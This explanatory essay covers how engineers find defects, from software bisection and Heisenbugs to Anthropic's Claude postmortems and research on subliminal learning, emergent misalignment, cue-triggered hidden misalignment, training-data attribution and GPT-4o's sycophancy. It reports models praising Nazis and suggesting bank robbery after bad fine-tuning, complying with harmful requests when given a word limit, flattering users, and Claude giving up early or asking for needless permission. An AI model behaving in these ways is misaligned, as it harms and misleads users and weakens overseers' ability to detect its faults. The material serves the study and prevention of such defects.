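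A record without failures applies only to the search method that produced it, because another method may find many flaws in the same system. In Anthropic's blind code reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 logic bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A team that used only the older model would soon have stopped finding bugs and might have concluded that the code was nearly clean.

A record without failures may also mean that few people have looked. Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code as a student, told the *Journal* that most hackers would have ignored something so old, assuming others had already examined it. If everyone assumes this, 27 years without a report is weak evidence that the code is sound.

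Code that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws, and enough searching and repairing ought to reduce that number. But most important programs do change, and each release may add flaws as fast as people remove them. Repairs also take time, and an attacker can still use a flaw until someone installs the repair. HackerOne, a company that handles bug reports for other firms, told the *Journal* that submissions had risen 76 per cent in a year, while the average time to fix a bug had risen from 160 days to 230.

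## Once a failure has been seen, why is its cause still hard to find?

An engineer who has seen a program fail usually starts by trying to make it fail again. If she succeeds, she has a test that separates faulty versions from working ones, and she can use it to search the program's history, which for a large program is a long series of small recorded changes. If the program worked in June and fails in December, the cause is probably one of the changes made in between.

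Suppose a programmer knows that one of 1,000 changes to a program caused a failure. She rebuilds the program as it was after the first 500 changes and runs the test. If the test fails, the faulty change is among those 500; otherwise, it came later. Either way, she has halved the number of candidates. Ten such steps leave only one change, and a million changes would take 20 steps, according to *git bisect primer* (2026).

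Programmers call this bisection, and Git, a widely used program for recording changes, automates it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, recommended it in *Re: Simple script that locks up my box with recent kernels* (2006) to a Linux user whose computer kept freezing. He wrote that he often used bisection when he was too lazy to think about what was going wrong, but warned that it becomes difficult when nobody can reliably reproduce the failure.

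### Failures that appear only sometimes

Ten steps are enough if the failure appears every time. But a failure may appear in only 0.8 per cent of requests, as one fault in Anthropic's Claude did in 2025. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the engineer must then send a faulty version about 373 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Ten steps therefore take about 3,730 requests, and a person or a program has to judge every answer.

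Even then, each faulty version has a 5 per cent chance of looking sound. One such mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the changes, and it will end at a change that did not cause the defect. If the change that caused it came very early, all ten steps would test faulty versions, and the chance of making no mistake would be 60 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent takes about 660 requests per step.

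In 2023, Richard Jones, a developer at the software company Red Hat, investigated an even rarer failure. A new version of Linux froze about once in every 1,000 starts. Tyson reports in *Dev Boots Linux 292,612 Times to Find Intel, AMD Kernel Bug* that Jones usually started each version 10,000 times before judging it, which leaves about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing the fault. After many days, he traced the fault to a change in how Linux timestamps its log messages. The final round of testing alone took 292,612 starts over 21 hours.

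Chance can also make a sound version look faulty. Google can't afford to run every test after every change, so when a test begins to fail, there are usually several suspects. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, studied 13,600 such cases at the company. In about 40 per cent of them no change was guilty, and the test had failed by chance. (An overloaded machine, for example, can make a test exceed its time limit.)

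The method first gives each change a probability of having caused the failure, and reserves some probability for the case where none of them did. Each test result then adjusts these probabilities. A pass rules out every change up to that point, while a failure only makes those changes more likely to be the cause. When one of the changes was the cause, the method found it about 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 96.1 per cent for plain bisection. Its advantage was much larger when none of them was. However, it treats every pass as reliable, so it wouldn't help with a fault that leaves 99.2 per cent of requests unaffected.

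### When it takes two changes

Bisection also assumes that a single change is to blame. Suppose change 300 introduces a flaw that is harmless until change 700 makes the program use that part of the code differently. Every version up to 699 works and every later one fails, so bisection identifies change 700, although change 300 may be the faulty one. Torvalds wrote that bisection finds what made a bug appear, which may not be its deeper cause. For Waymo's school-bus fault, bisection would have identified the new predictions of August 2025, not the older feature that made the cars drive on.

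Sometimes a failure comes from combining changes by separate teams, and neither team's version fails on its own. Kleine-König (2024), a Linux developer, answered a report of a computer that froze at startup. Bisection had ended at a merge, where Torvalds joined two lines of work. A merge can bring in hundreds of changes from each side, so the user still had a lot of searching to do.

Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, describes delta debugging, a method that can find two changes that cause a failure only in combination. It begins by testing each half of the changes separately. If the program works with either half alone but fails with both, the cause must include changes from each half. The method then searches each half in turn while keeping all of the other half in place. In Zeller's example, the program fails only if it includes both change 3 and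 change 6 out of eight changes.

| Test | Changes included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | works |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | works |
| 3 | 1, 2 and all of 5–8 | works |
| 4 | 3, 4 and all of 5–8 | fails |
| 5 | 3 and all of 5–8 | fails, so change 3 is needed |
| 6 | all of 1–4 and 5, 6 | fails |
| 7 | all of 1–4 and 5 | works, so change 6 is needed |

The method finds the pair in seven tests, although eight changes have 256 possible combinations. If two faults each cause the failure independently, the method finds only one, and the engineer has to undo it and search again for the other.

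Zeller tried this on a problem of his own. He had written DDD, a graphical front end for GDB, a program that helps programmers examine other programs as they run. DDD stopped working properly with a new release of GDB. Since the previous release, 178,000 lines had changed, and he had no record of the order of the changes. His software divided the differences into 8,721 pieces. Each rebuild took about six minutes, so trying the pieces one at a time would have taken 37 days.

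Most of the early tests gave no result, because an arbitrary mixture of old and new code often won't build or run. After 470 tests and 48 hours, the search narrowed the cause to a single line. Keeping related changes together found the same line in 289 tests and 20 hours.

The line contained help text in which someone had replaced "arguments" with "argument list", which was better English. GDB used this text in a reply that DDD read, and DDD could not interpret the new wording. The method had correctly identified the change that caused the failure, but most people would probably say the defect was in DDD, because it depended on the exact wording of a message. Zeller undid the change in his copy of GDB, and a later version of DDD accepted both wordings.

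The same procedure can search for the input that triggers a failure instead of the change that introduced it. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, apply it to a program's input. If a program crashes on a long file, the procedure removes parts of the file and keeps those needed to reproduce the crash.

### Bugs that vanish when someone looks

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of bug. Bohrbugs are solid, like the atom in the physicist Niels Bohr's model, and the same operation fails every time. Heisenbugs, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, go away when someone looks at them. People often explain the principle by saying that observing a thing disturbs it.

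Gray expected most bugs in mature software to be Heisenbugs, because testers find and remove the others. To check, he examined printing software logs from several dozen systems. When one process detected a fault, it stopped, and a second process retried the operation. Only one of the 132 software faults happened again on the retry.

That shows only that the other 131 went away on a retry, not that they would go away under observation. A retry may succeed because a full disk now has some space. Bruce Lindsay, an IBM database designer who was present when the term was coined, gives the stricter definition in ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay*. An engineer sees the system misbehaving and turns on tracing, which records what the program does step by step, and the problem disappears.

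Recording each step a program takes can make a failure disappear. The recording uses time and memory, so it can change which of two parallel processes finishes first, or where the program puts its data. The Remote Agent's failure to switch off its engine depended on this kind of timing, as did the software fault that silenced a power company's alarms before the North American blackout of 2003.

Engineers may not get a second chance to observe such a failure. Lindsay says customers whose database crashes once a week are angry about it but won't crash a working system again so that engineers can watch. So his team made the software save a great deal of information the first time it fails.

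Retrying also lets a system run well despite many defects. Gray guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code contained several thousand bugs, yet he calculated that software stopped a typical system only about once in 50 years. This benefits customers, but engineers have less to investigate when the system quietly recovers from a failure.

### Three faults in Claude at once

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. The company at first found the complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the three separate faults that engineers eventually found, all in the software that runs the model rather than in the model itself.

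The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of ordinary requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could handle very long prompts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4's requests were misrouted.

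If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people were badly affected while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's service, which also offers Claude, the share of misdirected requests never rose above 0.18 per cent.

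The second fault began on 25 August with a mistaken setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious mistake. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

Engineers saw a symptom of the third fault in December 2024, when they noticed that Claude, running on TPUs, sometimes lost the most probable next token at the setting that should always choose it. They added a workaround but did not trace the problem to a difference in precision until August 2025. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the calculation could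 then give different results for which token was most probable.

In late August they released new code to remove this mismatch, and took out the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second problem. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and a compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. When something hides a defect like this, engineers call it masking. The £20 maximum in the car park program masked a wrong sum in the same way.

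Bisecting Anthropic's changes would have led to the August code, a repair that did fix the fault it was meant to fix. Similarly, searching for the cause of the sudden rise in complaints on 29 August would have led to the change in how work was spread between servers. That change made the routing fault much worse, but the fault had already been there for more than three weeks.

The compiler bug behaved like one of Lindsay's Heisenbugs. It appeared only for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). It also depended on which operations ran just before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. They could never reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

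When several faults are active at once, complaints continue after one is repaired, so an engineer could easily conclude that a correct repair had been useless. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different kinds of chip, and Anthropic says the mixture looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

The company's evaluations (standard sets of test questions) did not detect the loss, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, much as Tandem's machines did. Small effects are also hard to see in a score. If 0.8 per cent of requests were misdirected, an evaluation of 500 questions would include about four of them. Even if all four answers changed from right to wrong, the score would fall by less than one percentage point, and chance alone can easily move it that much. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on the systems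 that serve real users, where a routing fault can affect the results.

Users supplied much of the information that the evaluations missed. Their descriptions of particular changes and their examples of odd answers helped engineers separate the faults, and their complaints about another model, Claude Opus 3, led engineers to reverse the third change for that model on 12 September. Other complaints were harder to follow up because privacy rules restrict when staff can read conversations that users haven't chosen to report.

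### A forgetful programming tool

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes.

| In effect | Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | Users found the answers less intelligent |
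| 26 March to 10 April | Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | Cheaper, faster restarts | The model forgot why it had done things |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep answers short | Less wordy answers | Worse programming |

The first change was deliberate, though the company came to regret it. The company's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting, but it had judged the shorter waits to be worth it. The second change contained a programming fault. Because each change affected different users at different times, their combined effect again looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

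Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. The model became forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Someone reading complaints about forgetfulness and about usage limits would have had little reason to suspect a single cause.

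The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews. It also passed unit tests of individual parts, end-to-end tests of the whole product, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The failure occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, an unusual condition that few tests are likely to include. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One affected how messages queued on servers that only staff used. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tested the public version. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

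Anthropic calls the idle session a "corner case". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the postmortem, had 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he prompted old sessions more than new ones.

During the investigation, staff gave two models the faulty change to review, along with the other code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and the staff already knew the change was faulty. The postmortem doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 flags harmless changes, which matters a great deal to anyone who reads its reviews.

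The third change was an instruction, in the text that Claude Code gives the model before the user's request, that limited the model to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, staff removed lines from this text one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction lowered quality in combination with other changes to the text, which may help explain why earlier tests missed it. A small drop is also hard to confirm, because distinguishing a score of 70 per cent from one of 67 with reasonable confidence takes about 1,900 questions for each version, if the two sets of results are independent.

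Anthropic says it could find and fix the problems because users sent in feedback or posted examples that others could reproduce. Some users gave much more detailed evidence. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports a complaint by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, that counted cases in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. These rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

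The analysis behind the complaint also appears in benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude itself produced it from 6,852 session files and linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that this update changed only the display. He pointed out that the files no longer contained the reasoning, so Claude may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He suggested two other changes that could have affected how much the model reasoned, including the lower default, but did not mention the caching fault.

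Laurenzo's side had good evidence that something was wrong but probably picked the wrong cause. The analysis also described a decline that began in February, though none of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem came before 4 March. One of Cherny's two suggestions might explain the earlier decline, because on 9 February Claude Code began letting the model set the length of its own reasoning.

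## Where is a defect in a learned system?

Most of the faults behind the complaints about Claude were in the software around the models, and Anthropic's engineers could reverse or correct the changes that caused them. When unwanted behaviour comes from training, engineers have no full specification to check it against and no faulty line of code to find, as they normally would with a software defect.

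A technician can measure whether a ventilator delivers the air its operator asked for. Saying exactly what a chatbot should do is much harder. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave and discourages flattery, but no document can give the right answer to every message a user might send. People can also disagree about whether a particular reply is warm or fawning.

Reading the program that runs a language model doesn't help much in locating a defect. The program does the same kinds of multiplication and addition for good and bad answers, and every line of it can be correct even when the answer is bad. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which training has fitted to more text than anyone could read.

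An engineer can search the training data or the weights for the cause of a defect, and the inputs for what triggers it.

### A love of wolves, passed on in numbers

The obvious way to find a defect in training data is to read the data and look for bad examples. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where this fails, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They told one model, the "teacher", that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and separators, and kept 10,000. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on these lists. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.)

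The student never saw the instruction about the animal, but it often picked up the preference. One model, Qwen2.5, mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals before this training and in up to 50.4 per cent afterwards.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves 97.9 per cent of the time with that prompt, but only 0.9 per cent of the time with a prompt that introduced it as Qwen. The preference also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, which has 16 million numbers, a LoRA correction of "rank 8" is the product of two thin tables with 64,000 numbers between them. Cat preferences passed on best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at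 rank 64, and neither passed on when the researchers trained all the weights. Cloud's team had found the effect more reliable in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method, so outsiders can't check whether the same limits apply there.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that whether a teacher's trait passes to a student through training data depends mostly on a few "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of training removes most of the effect. But someone who has only the list of numbers can't find them, because that requires knowing which teachers to compare.

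Cloud's team found that language models can't name the animal by inspecting the lists. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) recovers it from the dataset as a whole. The method calculates how well the model would predict the data if given a candidate prompt. On average, no prompt predicts the data better than the one that produced it, so the method looks for the prompt with the lowest prediction error. The true prompts had an error of 0.410, against 0.516 for the model's default prompt. The search reached 0.437, and in 18 of 20 runs it found a prompt that named the right animal. The earlier method it builds on did so in seven runs, and seven other techniques never did.

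The search also found the animal in datasets that had no visible effect on the student. Llama models, for example, hardly picked up any preference in ordinary training, but the preference appeared when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's prompt or trained a different part of the network. Whether data is harmful can therefore depend on the training method, much as OpenBSD's missing check was harmless until another flaw made it matter.

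What a student model has learned doesn't reliably show what its teacher model was like. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much each of 30 related preferences grew in the student. When the teacher liked emerald, the student's preference for green grew more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other preference grew more than the teacher's own.

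### Bad car advice and bank robbery

The effect of bad training examples can be hard to see even when the examples themselves are obvious. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

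In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

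Someone checking the car dataset would have seen that the advice was bad, but would have had much less reason to expect the trained model to suggest robbing banks. The form of the examples matters too. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the meaning the same, the rate of misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026).

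### Tracing behaviour back to examples

Training data attribution tries to measure how much each example contributed to a behaviour. One common approach estimates what would happen if an example counted slightly more in training. If φ is the amount of the behaviour and ℓ is the model's error on the example, the estimated influence is

−∇φ · H<sup>−1</sup>∇ℓ

Here ∇φ is the direction of weight change that would increase the behaviour fastest, and −∇ℓ is the direction in which training on the example pushes the weights. H<sup>−1</sup> adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data resists changes in each direction. When the two directions align, the example promotes the behaviour.

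*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates by removing examples and retraining. It used 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and an open model, OLMo 3.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after training (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 45 |
| A random 20 per cent | about 45 |
| The most influential 20 per cent | about 40 |
| The least influential 20 per cent | almost 55 |

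The influence estimates contain information, since removing different fifths of the data had opposite effects. But removing the 1,180 most influential examples left most of the misalignment in place. A random 5 per cent of the data was enough to produce roughly the full rate of misalignment, so no small group of examples was responsible. The most influential examples also differed from model to model, and the estimates worked best for the model that had produced them.

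In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) had more success with a fault that nobody had planted. The open model OLMo 2 refused harmful requests but complied about 7 per cent of the time if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. This is an interaction fault, because neither the request nor the word limit causes a failure alone.

The fault appeared during a training stage that uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. For each of the 378,341 pairs, Xiao and Aranguri fed both answers to the model as it was before this stage and recorded its activations, the intermediate results of its calculations. The difference between the two sets of activations shows roughly the direction in which training on the pair would push the model. They ranked the pairs by how closely this direction matched the change from refusing to complying.

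In some of the suspicious pairs, the "better" answer complied with a harmful request and the "worse" one refused. GPT-4o had graded the answers automatically, and nobody had caught the mistakes. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining cut the fault by 63 per cent, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78 per cent. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30. Either repair meant changing 8 per cent of the data, and some of the fault remained.

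*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the same kind of method worked on other behaviours but had only a weak effect on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when as many as 60,000 examples were filtered out. Attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single kind of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. Retraining without the suspected examples, as Paulo's and Xiao's teams did, is a much better check than an attribution score.

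### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

If the data doesn't reveal the cause, an engineer with white-box access can look at the weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), an influential early paper, suggested that even a successful search there might not tell her what to change. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, could complete correctly.

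Researchers have used causal tracing to locate a fact in a language model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they added random noise to the words "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability recovered. The layers that raised the probability most when restored seemed to hold the fact.

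They also edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for such edits, and close to zero at most other layers. Edits at layer 6 achieved 99 per cent of the possible improvement on average, and edits at every other layer they tested except the last achieved over 96 per cent. They could therefore change a fact by editing almost any layer, regardless of where tracing had located it. Frankl and colleagues similarly observed that many different repairs can remove the same failure from an ordinary program.

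More recent work has found internal features that do let researchers control a behaviour. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They selected 1,000 candidates, out of 2.1 million components, that became more active after training on bad advice. They added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o, or subtracted it in the misaligned versions, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The most powerful seemed to represent a toxic character. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the misaligned versions.

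This is a better result than Hase's for anyone who wants to change a model. But Wang and colleagues chose those ten components because changing them worked, so the result doesn't show that finding where a behaviour is stored will generally reveal how to alter it.

It is also unclear whether every misaligned model has the same internal fault. Li and colleagues calculated a "misalignment direction" for each of several fine-tuned models by comparing activations. The directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average score of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04, so they were practically unrelated. The medical model became more misaligned when the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found the toxic component active in every misaligned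 model they examined, including those trained on insecure code. The teams used different models and methods, so both results could be right.

Nief and colleagues traced the subliminal effect mostly to one word in the prompt. In a student with the default prompt, they switched the LoRA correction on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and most of the animal preference remained. When they switched it on everywhere except that word, the preference almost disappeared. This explains why changing the prompt could make the preference vanish, and it shows that locating a defect in the weights may be of little use without also locating where in the input it takes effect.

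### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can leave easily readable signs in its activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. They ran both versions on ordinary web text and recorded how the activations differed over the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into related words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, to exaggerate what it had learned. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", even though the web text was unrelated to baking.

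An AI agent given these clues and five exchanges with the models worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 per cent, with 50 exchanges. For the model that had learned a preference for cats from numbers, the clues alone were enough. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies such traits from the change in the student's weights, without the training data.

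Minder and colleagues see this mainly as a warning about experiments. The agent usually failed when they mixed the narrow examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Faults are therefore likely to be less visible in a product trained on many kinds of data at once. This matters for audits too, because researchers often test auditing methods on models with planted behaviours.

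### Equal scores, different models

Even if nobody can find the cause of a defect, it would help to know which inputs trigger the defect. Test scores can be misleading here because training can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification.

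Suppose every photograph in a collection shows either a cow in a field or a horse in a stable. One model learns to tell the animals apart by shape and another by the background. Both get every test photograph right, because the test set comes from the same collection. But the second model will mistake a cow in a stable for a horse, and testing on more photographs of the same sort won't reveal this.

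Dubiński and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training). The data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 in which the assistant answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, all in an unusual format. During training, they added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They hoped the odd behaviour would then appear only when the instruction was present.

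The method seemed to work in nine of the ten models, which rarely or never answered "Hitler" when asked for their names in the unusual format with no extra instruction. After the models were told to be funny when role-playing, some still never gave that name, while others gave it in up to 90 per cent of answers.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 benign examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment from insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues suspected that such repairs might only hide it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations and asked it eight general questions. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the answers were misaligned. When a prompt told the model to write its answer inside Python code, the rate rose to 25 per cent. With the same prompt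 and only 20 per cent insecure code, the rate was still 22.3 per cent.

The cue doesn't have to be technical. Another model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Training on benign conversations afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After training on 10,000 of them, 0.41 per cent of answers to the Python prompt were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The exact rate is uncertain because that is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from three training runs). Before any fine-tuning, the rate was zero.

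These triggers all resemble the bad training data, which suggests a way to search for others. Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from real conversations and used the original model's activations to measure how close each prompt was to the training examples. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answers tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before the narrow training could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. To use Li's method, though, a tester needs to know which training examples are bad.

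### Counting neurons

Before language models became common, researchers tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks. Ordinary code coverage is almost useless for them because nearly every input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the small units of calculation in a network, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this as the equivalent of checking that each statement in a program has run.

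The share of neurons that a test set activates distinguishes between test sets. Together, all 10,000 test images in a standard collection of handwritten digits activated only 57.7 per cent of the neurons in one network and 83.6 per cent in another. It seemed natural to generate more inputs until the remaining neurons became active.

But an active neuron doesn't correspond to a piece of behaviour the way a line of code often does. A single neuron can contribute to many different answers, and a wrong answer may depend on the exact outputs of thousands of neurons. If the threshold is 0.25, an output of 0.3 counts as covering the neuron, even if the failure occurs only at an output of 7. FFmpeg's tests had the same weakness, since they ran the faulty line millions of times with harmless slice numbers.

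Researchers responded with finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines one that divides each neuron's range of outputs in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes others that count pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. These measures catch more differences between inputs, but they still don't show whether any answer is wrong. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the main criticism in its title, which implies that a developer could raise coverage without making the network much more reliable.

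No single measure has replaced coverage, and some researchers still work on it. An alternative called surprise adequacy scores each test input by how much it differs from the training data, on the theory that a good set of tests should include surprising inputs. For language models, researchers have moved towards looking directly for changes in behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri found OLMo 2's fault by taking a random sample of real users' prompts, comparing the model's answers before and after a stage of training, and grouping the changes that seemed to come from similar training pairs. Most groups were harmless, such as more bold headings or longer replies to "Hello", but one contained harmful requests that the model had stopped refusing. This method can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but only if something in the sample triggers it.

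### The update that flattered everyone

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model praised users too readily and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing combinations would have been expensive because each combination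 needs its own trained model.

The update then went through evaluations, including those of behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training. If people tend to approve of flattery, their ratings will both train a model to flatter and give it a good score for doing so.

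Some expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable measurements and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a release in future, even when the measurements look good.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI replaced the whole model, it could remove the fault without finding which change had caused it.

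## Can a language model's rare failures be forecast before release?

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve the flattering version of GPT-4o measured flattery. Even a test that measures the right behaviour can miss it if it is rare enough. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users may then send it billions. By the rule of three, a model that handles 3,000 test queries without a failure could still fail a million times in every billion.

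### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A tester who tries two queries once each may get good answers to both, even if one would get a bad answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. The probability that a query gets a bad answer is called its elicitation probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

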